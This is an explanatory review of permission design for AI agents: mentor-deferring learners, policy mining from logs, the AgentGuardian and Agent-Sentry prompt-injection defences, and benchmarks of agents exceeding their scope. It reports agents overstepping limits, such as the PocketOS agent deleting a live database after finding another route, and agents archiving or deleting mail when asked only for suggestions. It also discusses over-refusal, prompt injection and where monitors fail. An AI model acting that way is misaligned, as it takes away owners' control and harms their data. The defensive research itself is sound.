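Strong but finite restraint can do badly whether a rule is good or bad. With 10,000 imaginary observations, 100 copies have a 75% chance of breaking a good rule at least once, and they are as unlikely to survive a bad rule as copies with a fixed prohibition. Brennan and colleagues conclude that fixed prohibitions suit situations where people agree on the right conduct and one violation could end the whole deployment, while learning suits those where human judgments are uncertain or may change. In their model, prohibiting the task action in every situation does worst whenever humans sometimes reward that action, which is evidence against a literal default-deny.

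Learned restraint can also wear off, unlike a prohibition. An agent that begins with one imaginary observation and then has 100 experiences that favor the rule will come to prefer breaking it after about 100 experiences in an environment that rewards only the task. It will probably first break the rule within 12 of those experiences. For an agent that begins with 10,000 imaginary observations, these figures are about 10,100 and 119.

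Mistaken prohibitions do more harm in the model than they would in most offices. If no copy takes the rewarded action, the whole deployment dies, whereas an assistant that wrongly withholds a draft only wastes some of the owner's time. Brennan and colleagues show that if refusal is not fatal, always following the rule can be best even when humans occasionally reward breaking it. An agent can then follow the rule strictly until its estimate of how often humans reward breaking it passes a threshold.

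That policy would suit a mailbox assistant, which could treat deletion as forbidden and still revise that rule later. But the learners in the model find out which action humans reward at every encounter, whatever they did themselves. A mailbox assistant that withholds an action doesn't get that feedback.

### Learners that defer to a mentor

Learning processes that include asking for help can have mathematical guarantees that are impossible without it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that cannot tell them apart may choose the wrong one and be stuck with low reward. Caution doesn't help, because refusing to choose could forfeit the high reward.

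Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent with a mentor, who may be a person or a procedure already known to be safe. The agent considers a large collection of world-models, which are possible descriptions of how its surroundings respond to its actions, and updates its belief in each. At every step it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable world-models until they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%.
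2. It finds the plan with the best worst-case result among those models.
3. It lets the mentor act instead if a sampled estimate of what the mentor would achieve is sufficiently higher, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world-model and the mentor's way of acting are among those the agent considers, and that real rewards never fall below some positive amount. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls toward zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before.

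That last result follows from an argument about missing evidence. For any event, such as the loss of a signed contract, there is a world-model that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can count against this model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the model among those it considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. Because this holds for any event, designers don't have to list the disasters or even know how to describe them.

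The result gives a reason for default-deny that doesn't depend on the owner's silence. The agent avoids actions nobody has taken because it cannot rule out terrible consequences. Cohen and Hutter add that it will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. But the protection covers only first occurrences. Once the owner has deleted one message, deletion has a precedent, although losing the only copy of a contract may still have none.

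The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the agent causes a given event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where β is the share of belief that the agent covers, w is its initial belief in the true world-model, and c is the plausibility of the disastrous version of that model relative to the true one. If c and w are both 1%, keeping the bound at 1% requires a β of 99.9999%. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action would raise w, and demonstrations could too. The agent can also be computed only with very simple collections of world-models, and the performance theorems don't establish how long it takes to match the mentor.

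In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent either acts or asks a mentor at each step, and never learns how risky its choices were. It doesn't need beliefs about every possible world. The goal is for the agent to be almost as likely as the mentor to get through all the steps without a catastrophe, while asking for help on a share of steps that shrinks as the number of steps grows.

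There is a proof that if an agent's questions to its mentor become rare, the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in some situations, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, where an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. The agent has to guess in the sections it never asked about, and the small risks from its wrong guesses accumulate. For example, a risk of 1 in 1,000 at each of 10,000 steps leaves about a 0.005% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

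The guarantee is possible under two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known family that a standard algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent must also be able to transfer advice between similar situations, so an action the mentor chose in one must be almost as safe in another that closely resembles it. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks the mentor when the current situation isn't close enough to any it has asked about before. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total risk approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

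The 2025 paper extends this to settings where actions affect later situations and the agent cannot start again. Its average reward per step approaches the mentor's, so the agent also gets useful work done. The drawback is the number of questions it asks, which grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2) for T steps and situations described by n numbers. Leaving out constant factors, that is about 100,000 questions in a million steps when n = 2.

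| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of a million steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 53% |

An email could easily need more than ten. These are worst-case figures for an agent that starts with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues expect initial data to improve them considerably. So a record of demonstrations could reduce the number of questions even if it didn't settle what is forbidden.

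The agent must also recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which current methods can't do. Suppose the assistant has permission to answer Sam, and a fraudster writes from an address that differs from Sam's by one letter. If the assistant judges similarity by wording, it treats the message as familiar and answers without asking. The assumption about similar situations holds only if the assistant's description of a message captures what makes that message dangerous.

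### When inaction does the damage

All these calculations and theorems treat refusing or waiting for the mentor as safe. This assumption is usually reasonable, and it is the main argument for default-deny as the cautious choice. It is wrong when something bad will happen unless the assistant acts.

Let D be the loss from not taking an action that the owner would have accepted. Acting now beats refusing when p is below (B + D)/(B + D + H). Suppose a colleague has found a serious error in the message scheduled for five o'clock. If the assistant puts the message on hold, the owner can still send it later, so H is about 1. If the assistant does nothing, a customer receives false information that nobody can take back, so B + D might be 100. The assistant should therefore hold the message unless it is more than 99% sure that the owner would object.

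Under strict default-deny, the assistant doesn't hold the message, so it goes out. The assistant can ask first, but if the owner doesn't answer before five, the message still goes out. Inaction is irreversible here, while holding the message leaves open whether to send it, so the argument from option value supports holding it.

Undo periods create the same situation. Under Railway's 48-hour rule, a deletion becomes final if nobody reverses it. Suppose an assistant notices on the second evening that someone deleted a folder by accident. If the demonstrations never included restoring a folder, default-deny stops the assistant from doing so, and the loss becomes permanent. Lemkin could likewise have lost his data for good by believing that a restoration would not work.

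*SIGMA*'s argument assumes that delays are usually harmless. The owner can ask for a missing draft tomorrow, but an unanswered invitation to bid on a contract may have expired by then. An assistant should therefore check for deadlines before assuming that a task can wait.

A strong objection to exceptions for harmful inaction is that almost any problem can be described as urgent. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume to fix a problem. A stricter exception would allow an undemonstrated action only if it prevents a permanent loss and is easy to reverse. Holding a message and restoring a folder both qualify. Deleting old mail to make room in a full mailbox doesn't, although the new messages the mailbox is rejecting may be a real loss. The assistant could instead move large attachments to a shared drive, if it can reach one, and tell the owner.

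Too much refusal can also lead people to remove the protection. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026), a paper on AI tutors that withhold answers so that students think for themselves, cites a study in which half of 885 students switched off the restrictions when they could. In another study it cites, pupils whose tutor only asked questions did the minimum at first and later refused to take part. An owner who wants safe mail differs from students who want quick answers, but an owner who has to write every draft by hand has a similar reason to turn the restrictions off, and the setting that allows drafts may also allow deletions.

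## Least privilege and allowlists built from recorded behaviour

Security engineers mostly chose default-deny for ordinary programs. They based this choice partly on whether anyone notices a mistake, separately from how likely or harmful the mistake is.

### Which mistakes people notice

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computer security. One is least privilege, which means every program and user should have only the access their task needs. Another is fail-safe defaults, which means a system should refuse a request unless something grants it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

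A system can follow one of these principles and break the other. Suppose the mailbox assistant holds Google's broadest Gmail permission. Google refuses any request the permission doesn't cover, as fail-safe defaults require. But the permission allows permanent deletion, which the assistant doesn't need for its job, so granting it violates least privilege.

Least privilege can also rule out actions the owner would accept. If the owner would accept reminders but the job never calls for them, reminders are in the permitted set but not on a least-privilege list. Leaving them off limits the damage when something goes wrong. The PocketOS agent could delete a live database because the access token it found allowed deletions. If the token had carried only the access its original purpose required, which presumably didn't include deleting storage volumes, the agent's wrong guess would not have deleted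 the database.

Saltzer and Schroeder defend fail-safe defaults by comparing the effects of mistakes. Designers of a large system will overlook some files and operations, and programmers will make errors. When the system works from a list of permissions, a mistake usually causes a wrong refusal, and an administrator corrects the list after somebody who can't do their job complains. A mistake in a system that works from a list of prohibitions usually gives somebody access they shouldn't have. Since everybody can still work, it may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

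This argument would hold even if both errors did the same harm each day. At one unit per day, a refusal that someone reports after two days does 2 units of harm, and a permission that nobody notices for a year does 365.

The argument for default-deny assumes that a person who is refused will complain. Nobody complains about a draft that an assistant never wrote, so that wrong refusal can last as long as a wrong permission would. An agent may also look for another route when refused, as the PocketOS agent did when its credentials failed. A default-deny assistant therefore needs to tell the owner what it held back, for example in a weekly list of refused actions. Without such a report, default-deny loses much of the advantage Saltzer and Schroeder claimed for it.

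### Turning logs into rules

Writing a list of permissions takes a lot of work in an organization with thousands of users and files. Policy mining automates part of this work by deriving access rules from existing records, often logs of what people have done.

*Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (Xu and Stoller, 2018; first published in 2014) describes a program that mines attribute-based rules. Such a rule describes people and resources instead of naming them, for example by letting anyone who teaches a course add scores to its gradebook.

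A log records only the permissions that people used, so it gives a lower bound on the permissions they hold. A policy that copied the log would stop a teacher from opening a gradebook for the first time. The mined policy must therefore grant some permissions that the log doesn't contain, which Xu and Stoller call over-assignments. It may also refuse some that the log does contain, called under-assignments, because the old system may have allowed things it shouldn't have. An over-assignment is overreach only if the owner wouldn't accept it. For example, the owner would accept a rule that allows a reply to Dana, even if the mailbox log contains none.

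The program works in four steps:

1. It picks a log entry that no rule covers yet and describes the user, the resource and the operation by their attributes.
2. It tries more general versions of this rule, replacing specific values with relationships such as "the user teaches the course that the gradebook belongs to", and keeps the version that scores best.
3. Once the rules cover the whole log, it merges and simplifies them.
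4. It selects the best rules until they cover the log again, and discards the rest.

In one worked example, the log has three entries: a lecturer adds a score to a course's gradebook, the lecturer reads a score, and a teaching assistant on the same course adds a score. The program ends up with a single rule, which lets anyone who teaches a course add and read scores in its gradebook. The log has no entry for the teaching assistant reading a score, but the rule permits it, as did the policy Xu and Stoller used to generate the log.

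To choose between policies, the program uses a quality measure in which lower is better:

Q = S + w₁ × (O / U) + w₂ × F

S is the size of the policy, roughly the number of values and conditions in its rules. O is the number of over-assignments, U is the number of users, and F is the share of log entries that the policy would refuse. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much the last two terms matter.

Suppose a longer mailbox log shows the assistant replying to six of the company's ten employees. One candidate rule lists the six people, and the other uses a wildcard pattern that matches any company address. Counting one unit for the reply operation and one for each name or pattern, the first rule has size 7 and the second has size 2. The assistant is the only user, so U is 1, and both rules cover the whole log, so F is 0.

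| Rule | Size | Over-assignments | Q if w₁ = 1 | Q if w₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to these six people | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Reply to any company address | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The program picks the wildcard when w₁ is 1 and the exact list when it is 2, switching at 1.25. With a very large weight, it would refuse everything outside the log, which is default-deny applied literally. With a weight of zero, it would take the shortest rule, however much it permitted. The log is the same in every case, so the weight reflects an assumption about how complete the log is.

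Xu and Stoller set the weight this way. They define completeness, c, as the share of permissions in the true policy that appear in the log at least once, and use w₁ = 50c − 15, which gives 15 at 60% completeness and 35 at 100%. In practice nobody knows the completeness, but a rough estimate was enough in their tests. When the true completeness was 80% and the estimate ranged from 70% to 90%, the overlap between the mined and true policies changed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

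The other weight, w₂, decides whether rare entries are kept. Suppose one of 20 logged replies went to a supplier. Adding the supplier to the exact list increases the list's size by 1, and leaving the supplier out adds a penalty of w₂/20, so the program drops the supplier if w₂ is below 20. Dropping the supplier is correct if the reply was a mistake, but not if the supplier has a real question once a year.

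To test the program, Xu and Stoller generated logs from known policies and compared the policies it mined with the originals. They used four handwritten policies, for a university, a hospital, project management and a video service, and a set of randomly generated ones. They measured the overlap between two policies as the number of permissions in both divided by the number in at least one.

| Completeness of the log | Overlap with the true policy | Share of granted permissions that were wrong | Wrong refusals, relative to permissions granted |
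|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 to 1.00 | At most about 1% | At most about 1% |
| 80% or more | Above 0.94 | Below 3% | Below 5% |
| 60% or more | Above 0.85 | Below 3% | Below 5% for the handwritten policies |

At 60% completeness, copying the log would have given an overlap of 0.6, while the mined policies averaged 0.95. However, the test suited the program because there was always a neat attribute-based rule to find. In contrast, the mailbox owner may accept replies to one customer but not another for reasons not recorded in any address book.

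The program also generalizes over people and resources but not over kinds of action. It can extend an operation from a lecturer to a teaching assistant, but it never permits an operation that is not in the log. In the mailbox example, it could learn that the assistant may reply to Dana, but it would still deny drafts and reminders, which plain default-deny also wrongly denies.

### Sparse logs and human review

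Real logs can be much sparser. In *The Next 700 Policy Miners*, Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues (2019) developed a general method for building policy miners and tested it on four logs of access requests that Amazon released for a competition in 2013. These logs contained only about 7% of all possible requests, whether permitted or not, so the figure isn't comparable with Xu and Stoller's completeness. The mined policies correctly authorized at least 40% of future requests on every log and 80% on some.

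The mined policies wrongly authorized fewer than 5% of the requests they should have refused, but Cotrini and colleagues had considered only policies that met this limit. Even a 5% rate can mean many wrong permissions. Suppose an organization would accept 100 of 1,000 possible requests. A mined policy would grant 40 to 80 of those, and a 5% error rate on the other 900 would wrongly grant 45 more. Cotrini and colleagues conclude that an administrator must review the policy and decide on groups of requests that the log barely covers. They value the miner because it reduces that work.

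People can only review rules they can read, and mined rules often look like code. Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, use language models before and after mining. One model writes the code that loads an organization's logs into a mining algorithm that, like Xu and Stoller's, works from individual log entries. The algorithm is fixed, so the model can't invent rules. A model then explains the mined rules in plain language so that managers can correct them. Kumar and colleagues stress that logs also record manual changes and undocumented old settings, so managers have to judge whether current practice is what they want, as well as whether the summary describes it correctly.

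People may also add prohibitions by hand, but these often block requests that the policy allows. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) turned sentences such as "only X may do this" from five public policies into rules that always refuse. They then checked every possible request against the full policy. Of the 23 prohibitions that one of the researchers had derived from explicit restrictions, 16 blocked something the policy allowed, as did 63 of the 109 derived by three language models. If enforced without checking, the four sets of prohibitions would have blocked between 16% and 78% of everything the policies granted.

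Almost all of these conflicts arose because a restriction in one part of a document didn't apply to permissions granted elsewhere. An office handbook's chapter on invoices might state that only accounts staff may write to suppliers, while its chapter on holidays states that whoever is on duty may answer anyone. A blanket ban taken from the invoice chapter would stop the person on duty from answering suppliers. If the mailbox owner adds prohibitions to a learned list, a program can at least check whether they conflict with the recorded actions.

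Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also found that ranking candidate permission and refusal rules and keeping only the top few can produce a list that refuses everything. Under the two most common ranking methods, only one kind of rule survived in all 24 combinations they tried, because permitted requests were much rarer than refused ones. They point out that a rule set that denies everything looks plausible in a security system. An administrator who tested it only on forbidden requests would see it pass every test.

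### Amazon's policy generator

Cloud providers now offer a simple version of policy mining as a product. *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes the tool from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. An administrator chooses a user or a role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on. The tool reads up to 90 days of activity logs for that user or role and drafts a policy containing the services and actions used. The administrator edits and attaches the draft, and can then remove the broader permissions it replaces.

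The documentation lists several gaps:

- The tool doesn't identify individual actions on data, such as reading a file in Amazon's S3 storage service.
- It omits the action of passing a role to another service, because the activity log doesn't track it.
- For some services it can tell only that the role used the service, so the administrator must choose the actions.
- It leaves placeholders where the policy should name specific resources, such as a particular storage folder.

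The first three gaps can cause over-restriction, because the draft lacks permissions that the program needs. The placeholders can cause overreach if an administrator fills them with a wildcard. A policy that lets a program delete "any volume" doesn't distinguish a test database from a live one, the distinction that mattered at PocketOS. The tool also reviews requests that the system denied, so the administrator should check that none of them has become a permission.

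A log can also miss infrequent tasks. If the mailbox owner sends a year's correspondence to the auditors once a year, a 90-day log has about a 75% chance of missing it. Amazon recommends choosing the shortest possible period because the tool then runs faster, but a shorter log is less complete, so the drafted policy wrongly refuses more requests. If a refusal affects a yearly task, the user may not discover it for months.

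### Learning an agent's normal routine

Programs that run on fixed code tend to repeat the same actions. An AI agent can take a different route to the same result each time, so a list of its past actions is a weaker guide to what it will need. In *AgentGuardian* (January 2026), Abaev, Klimov and colleagues try to capture the agent's routine as well as its actions.

Their system starts with a staging phase, a trial period in which people use the agent for ordinary work while the system records every tool it calls. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during this period. From the records the system builds three kinds of limit:

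- **Order:** A graph shows which tool followed which. If the agent always listed the files in a folder before reading one, it may not start by reading.
- **Inputs:** The system groups similar inputs and turns each group into a text pattern, with a language model writing the final version. Several staff addresses might become "anything ending in the company's domain".
- **Quantities:** The system records ranges for the length of inputs and outputs, processing time and hour of the day.

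When the agent later calls a tool, the system checks all three. If the call breaks a limit, the system raises an alert and informs the agent's language model, and in critical cases it can end the run.

Patterns can make a default-deny policy looser than its description suggests. Abaev and colleagues describe their example policy for a file-reading agent as limiting it to text files in two folders called Cars and AI. But the printed pattern also has an alternative that matches any name without spaces, so it allows every text file under the working folder whose path contains no spaces, and the restrictions on the two folders have no effect. Someone who read only the description would miss this.

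The pattern for a file-writing tool accepted practically any text after 10 recorded inputs in the staging phase, but was much narrower after 60. A literal default-deny list starts strict and loosens as examples arrive, but here the model generalized too far from a few varied examples and became stricter when it had more. An owner who ended the trial early would get an allowlist that permits nearly everything, and would see no refusals to alert them.

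Abaev and colleagues tested the system on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each, they used 60 ordinary requests for staging, then tested 40 new ordinary requests and 10 meant to break the policy.

| | Research assistant | IT support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests wrongly blocked | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
| Ordinary requests flagged after the agent's own errors | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 |
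| Violations stopped | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 |

The six requests in the middle row were legitimate, but the agent's language model invented a file name or chose an irrelevant tool, and the system caught the error. Abaev and colleagues count these as the model's failures. Together with the eight wrong refusals, they mean that users had problems with 14 of 80 ordinary requests (17.5%). Four of the wrong refusals came from unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other four came from steps that hadn't occurred in staging.

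The figure for violations is less certain because there were only 20 of them, and two misses in 20 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 32%. Some violations were also easy to spot. The published examples for the research assistant include a request to use a Windows system folder and an email address with two @ signs, where a real attacker would use a working address.

### Sending doubtful cases to a judge

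AgentGuardian has to decide every case from its records. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, March 2026) uses records for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It is designed to defend against prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read.

The system records where each value in an agent's action came from, such as the user's request, a trusted source like the user's own contact list, or outside text like an incoming email. It then checks each action that has external effects, such as sending or deleting something, in up to three layers:

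1. A classifier looks at the order of the steps and the origins of the values, and decides to allow the action, block it or pass it on. One version is a statistical model that learned from legitimate runs and successful attacks. The other combines eleven simple tests into rules.
2. For undecided actions, the system consults an allowlist of sensitive values from earlier legitimate runs, such as recipients and account numbers. It allows the action if the values are familiar and come from trusted sources.
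3. If doubt remains, a language model reads the user's request with short extracts from the outside text and decides whether the action fits.

Suppose the mailbox owner asks the assistant to answer the latest invoice question. The assistant takes Sam's address from the incoming message, which is untrusted because it is outside text. Even if the address is on the allowlist, the action therefore goes to the judge, which allows it because the owner asked for a reply. If the owner had asked only for a summary, the judge would have no reason to allow an email to Sam.

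A plain list of addresses can't make this distinction. In one of the tests, some users want to email a colleague called Lily, and in another task an attacker wants the agent to email her. A list that includes Lily lets the attack through, and one that leaves her out blocks the legitimate requests. Sequeira and colleagues attribute Progent's results to this limitation. Progent, which uses handwritten rules, stopped 97.7% of attacks on their new benchmark but also blocked 30.8% of legitimate runs.

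The classifier's training data includes attacks, which give it the examples of forbidden actions that demonstrations usually lack and make it less of a pure allowlist. The version with simple tests allows an action by default when none of its rules applies. An action that the classifier didn't learn to flag from the attack examples can therefore pass without reaching the allowlist or the judge.

Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on seven agents, using 5,380 recorded runs from their own benchmark and 670 from two older ones.

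| Test | Statistical version: legitimate runs wrongly blocked | Statistical version: attacks stopped | Simple tests: legitimate runs wrongly blocked | Simple tests: attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark, runs held back from training | 3.6% | 96.8% | 10.7% | 95.3% |
| Older benchmarks, after training only on the new one | 35.6% | 90.9% | 20.9% | 95.0% |
| Older benchmarks, runs held back from training | 30.9% | 91.2% | 12.9% | 93.2% |
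| Older benchmarks, same runs for training and testing | Not tested | Not tested | 4.9% | 94.3% |

The abstract reports the bottom row, in which the system had already seen every run it was tested on. An office that installs such a system will at first get results closer to the two middle rows, because its work won't match the training data. In those rows, the system still stopped more than 90% of attacks, but it blocked between an eighth and a third of legitimate work. Sequeira and colleagues point out that the older benchmarks contain few legitimate runs to learn from. Users in those benchmarks also tend to leave every detail to an outside file, as in a request to pay whatever bill the file describes. These legitimate actions resemble attacks because all the sensitive values come from outside.

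With a carefully tuned prompt, the judge alone wrongly blocked 2.0% of legitimate runs on the new benchmark and stopped 95.4% of attacks, about as good as the whole system. With an untuned prompt, it wrongly blocked 18.0% of legitimate runs and stopped 75.5% of attacks. The records therefore mostly add speed, along with some protection against a badly written prompt. With the statistical classifier, only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge, and the average delay fell from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 seconds per run.

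### Where learned allowlists fail

The most predictable failure of an allowlist built from recorded behaviour is that it blocks rare but legitimate tasks. A yearly audit may happen outside the recording period, or a program that filters out unusual entries may remove it from the log. Abaev and colleagues suggest dropping rare inputs from the staging records with a minimum-frequency threshold or a manual review. A threshold can't tell an annual task from a mistake when each appears once, but a person often can, so the few entries near the threshold are worth reviewing manually.

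Tasks also change after the recording ends. AgentGuardian's example policy allows an agent to read files between 07:33 and 20:25, the earliest and latest times in its records. The system lets an input run somewhat over the length limit, but it enforces the hours exactly. If a colleague starts work at 07:00, the agent will refuse to read files for them until someone updates the policy. Sequeira and colleagues propose updating their system regularly with newly observed runs. But a system that blocks new behavior never records it as a success, so the updates will mostly confirm the old list unless somebody reviews what was blocked.

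Contaminated records cause the opposite mistake. If an attack succeeds during the staging phase, the system learns it as normal behavior. Filtering out rare entries can catch a single incident but misses harmful actions that recur. If a mailbox still sends a daily copy of its messages to someone who left the company last year, that action will be among the most frequent in the log, and a miner will treat it as well established. The agent's own errors can also contaminate the records. When Abaev and colleagues replaced the agents' language model with a smaller one, 24 of 40 ordinary requests to the research assistant went wrong, as did 13 of 40 to the IT agent. They report that such errors carry over into the records and produce worse policies. An owner should check that the recorded runs gave acceptable results before deriving rules from them.

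Steps that are harmless alone can do harm together. Abaev and colleagues describe an agent that exports sensitive data to a temporary file and then emails the file. Sequeira and colleagues describe an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it, which would hide the theft from the owner. An allowlist that contains both steps permits the sequence. A policy built from a graph of observed sequences would block it if no recorded run forwarded a message and then deleted it.

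A graph that stores only which tool may follow which can still permit harmful actions. Suppose that in one recorded run the mailbox owner reads a payroll message and archives it, and in another the owner reads Sam's question and replies to him. The graph then permits reading followed by replying, so it doesn't stop the assistant from reading the payroll message and sending its contents to Sam. AgentGuardian's example policy lists the whole series of steps that must come before each tool, which rules out some unfamiliar combinations but not this one, because the tools run in a recorded order and only the content is wrong.

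Tracking where values come from addresses the problem more directly, but it depends on accurate records. In Agent-Sentry, the agent's own language model reports the source of each value, and the system can verify only some of these reports. Sequeira and colleagues also acknowledge that their judge won't reliably catch a fake invoice that differs from a real one only in its account number. The user did ask the agent to pay the invoice, and the steps are the usual ones. The allowlist can still show that the account number is new. A cautious owner could require the assistant to ask before paying an unfamiliar account, and would have to answer one question for each new supplier.

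## What language-model agents do when limits are unstated

Without allowlists or judges to restrict an agent from outside, the language model has to infer the limits of its permission from the user's words and from what it has seen the user accept. Most measurements of how well models do this date from May 2026 or later, and newer models have already replaced the models used in the earliest tests.

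### Learning a limit from permitted requests

The experiment closest to learning from demonstrations comes from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They had a model generate 300 conversations about email, code, project management and finance, and checked them by hand. Each conversation has three parts:

1. The user gives the agent some kind of work to handle for another person, without mentioning what this excludes.
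2. The other person makes 1, 3, 5 or 10 requests that fall within this scope.
3. One request arrives that falls outside it, which the agent should not carry out.

In the mailbox, the owner might let the assistant handle Sam's invoice questions. Sam asks several, then asks the assistant to give him access to the whole mailbox. In 129 of the 300 conversations, carrying out the last request would have meant destroying something, impersonating someone or leaking data. In the others, it would have meant a different kind of action with similar or somewhat higher risk.

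Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran each conversation with and without the second part.

| Model | Carried out the out-of-scope request, no history | Carried it out after a history of permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

When the last request was within scope, the models carried it out in 91.6% to 95.0% of cases without a history and in 93.0% to 94.0% with one, so they had not simply become passive.

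Without a history, the models refused about two thirds of the out-of-scope requests, so they followed neither default consistently. A history of only permitted requests made all three more restrictive, as the size principle predicts for examples drawn from the permitted set. The share of out-of-scope requests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out fell by three quarters. The other two models changed modestly and still carried out about one in four.

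The result is limited evidence about learning from demonstrations because every conversation began with a scope stated in words. The history may have helped the models interpret that scope without being enough to establish one. An assistant that has only recordings starts without a stated scope. The main figures also combine histories of 1 to 10 requests, so they don't show whether ten examples restrict a model more than one does.

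The experiment also has no requests that differ from the history but that the user would accept, so it measures overreach on new actions but not over-restriction. A model that refused anything unusual would score as well as one that understood the user's limits. In the mailbox example, this is like testing whether the assistant refuses to change the access settings without testing whether it would still write a draft.

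A second experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an explicit limit. In 100 scenarios, a colleague forwards an email from an outside contact and asks the agent to do an internal task that the user has authorized, such as creating a ticket, and to send the outside contact a message that the user has not approved. The user's instructions name the colleague and the authorized tasks, and in half of the runs they also say that outside communication needs the user's sign-off.

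Without that sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outside contact in 6 of the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did, and GPT-5.2 did in 12. All three still completed the authorized task at a high rate. The mailbox owner has the same limit in mind for outside replies. For GPT-5.4, the sentence removed a kind of mistake that a history of permitted requests had only reduced, though the two experiments used different scenarios.

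### Removing a statement of scope

Qu and colleagues, whose folder-tidying example appeared earlier, measured the effect of a written scope more directly. They gave agents pairs of prompts that were identical except for a block titled "Scope of consent" in one of them. In the first comparison, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran 76 scenarios with each of three models. The table shows the share of runs with at least one overeager action.

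| Model inside Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% reported for Claude Code in the abstract came from Claude Code running GLM-4.6, a model from another company. With Anthropic's model, the rise was smaller but still significant.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues selected the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound. When they also varied the prompt style, folder clutter and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. In a repeat with another random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the scope block was 6.6%, compared with 21.1% the first time.

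Qu and colleagues regard a stated scope as a flaw in a benchmark because the agent can check its actions against the text instead of inferring the boundary. For a user, a stated scope is an advantage. The mailbox owner wants the assistant to leave the access settings alone and has no reason to care whether it inferred that limit or was told.

Qu and colleagues ran 500 scenarios in four coding agents with permission checks switched off. The program around the model affected the agents' behavior more than the choice of model did. OpenHands tended to stop and ask whether to continue, while the other three tended to go ahead.

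| Agent program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, so a buyer cannot look up a fixed default for a model. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other frameworks, so its caution did not visibly reduce task completion, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. The automatic judge was somewhat too strict. In a sample of 50 runs, a human reviewer agreed with 76% of its positive verdicts, and all the disagreements involved one type of scenario.

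Newer models have the same problem. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her mailbox she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes some promotions. She loses nothing of value, so the agent would pass a test that measured only harm, even though she had asked only for suggestions.

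The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as completion, and which actions are outside the assignment. The agent can still take those actions in the test environment, and a simulated user answers if it asks. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, ran every task in three agent programs and at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs in October 2026.

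The agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate was lowest, at 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's agent software, and highest, at 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 in the same software. The test situations resemble past failures, so these rates probably overstate how often agents overstep in routine work.

More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Potential harm also made little difference. In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not. Nichols and Gaus found that people, by contrast, are more reluctant to assume an unmentioned action is allowed if it could cause harm.

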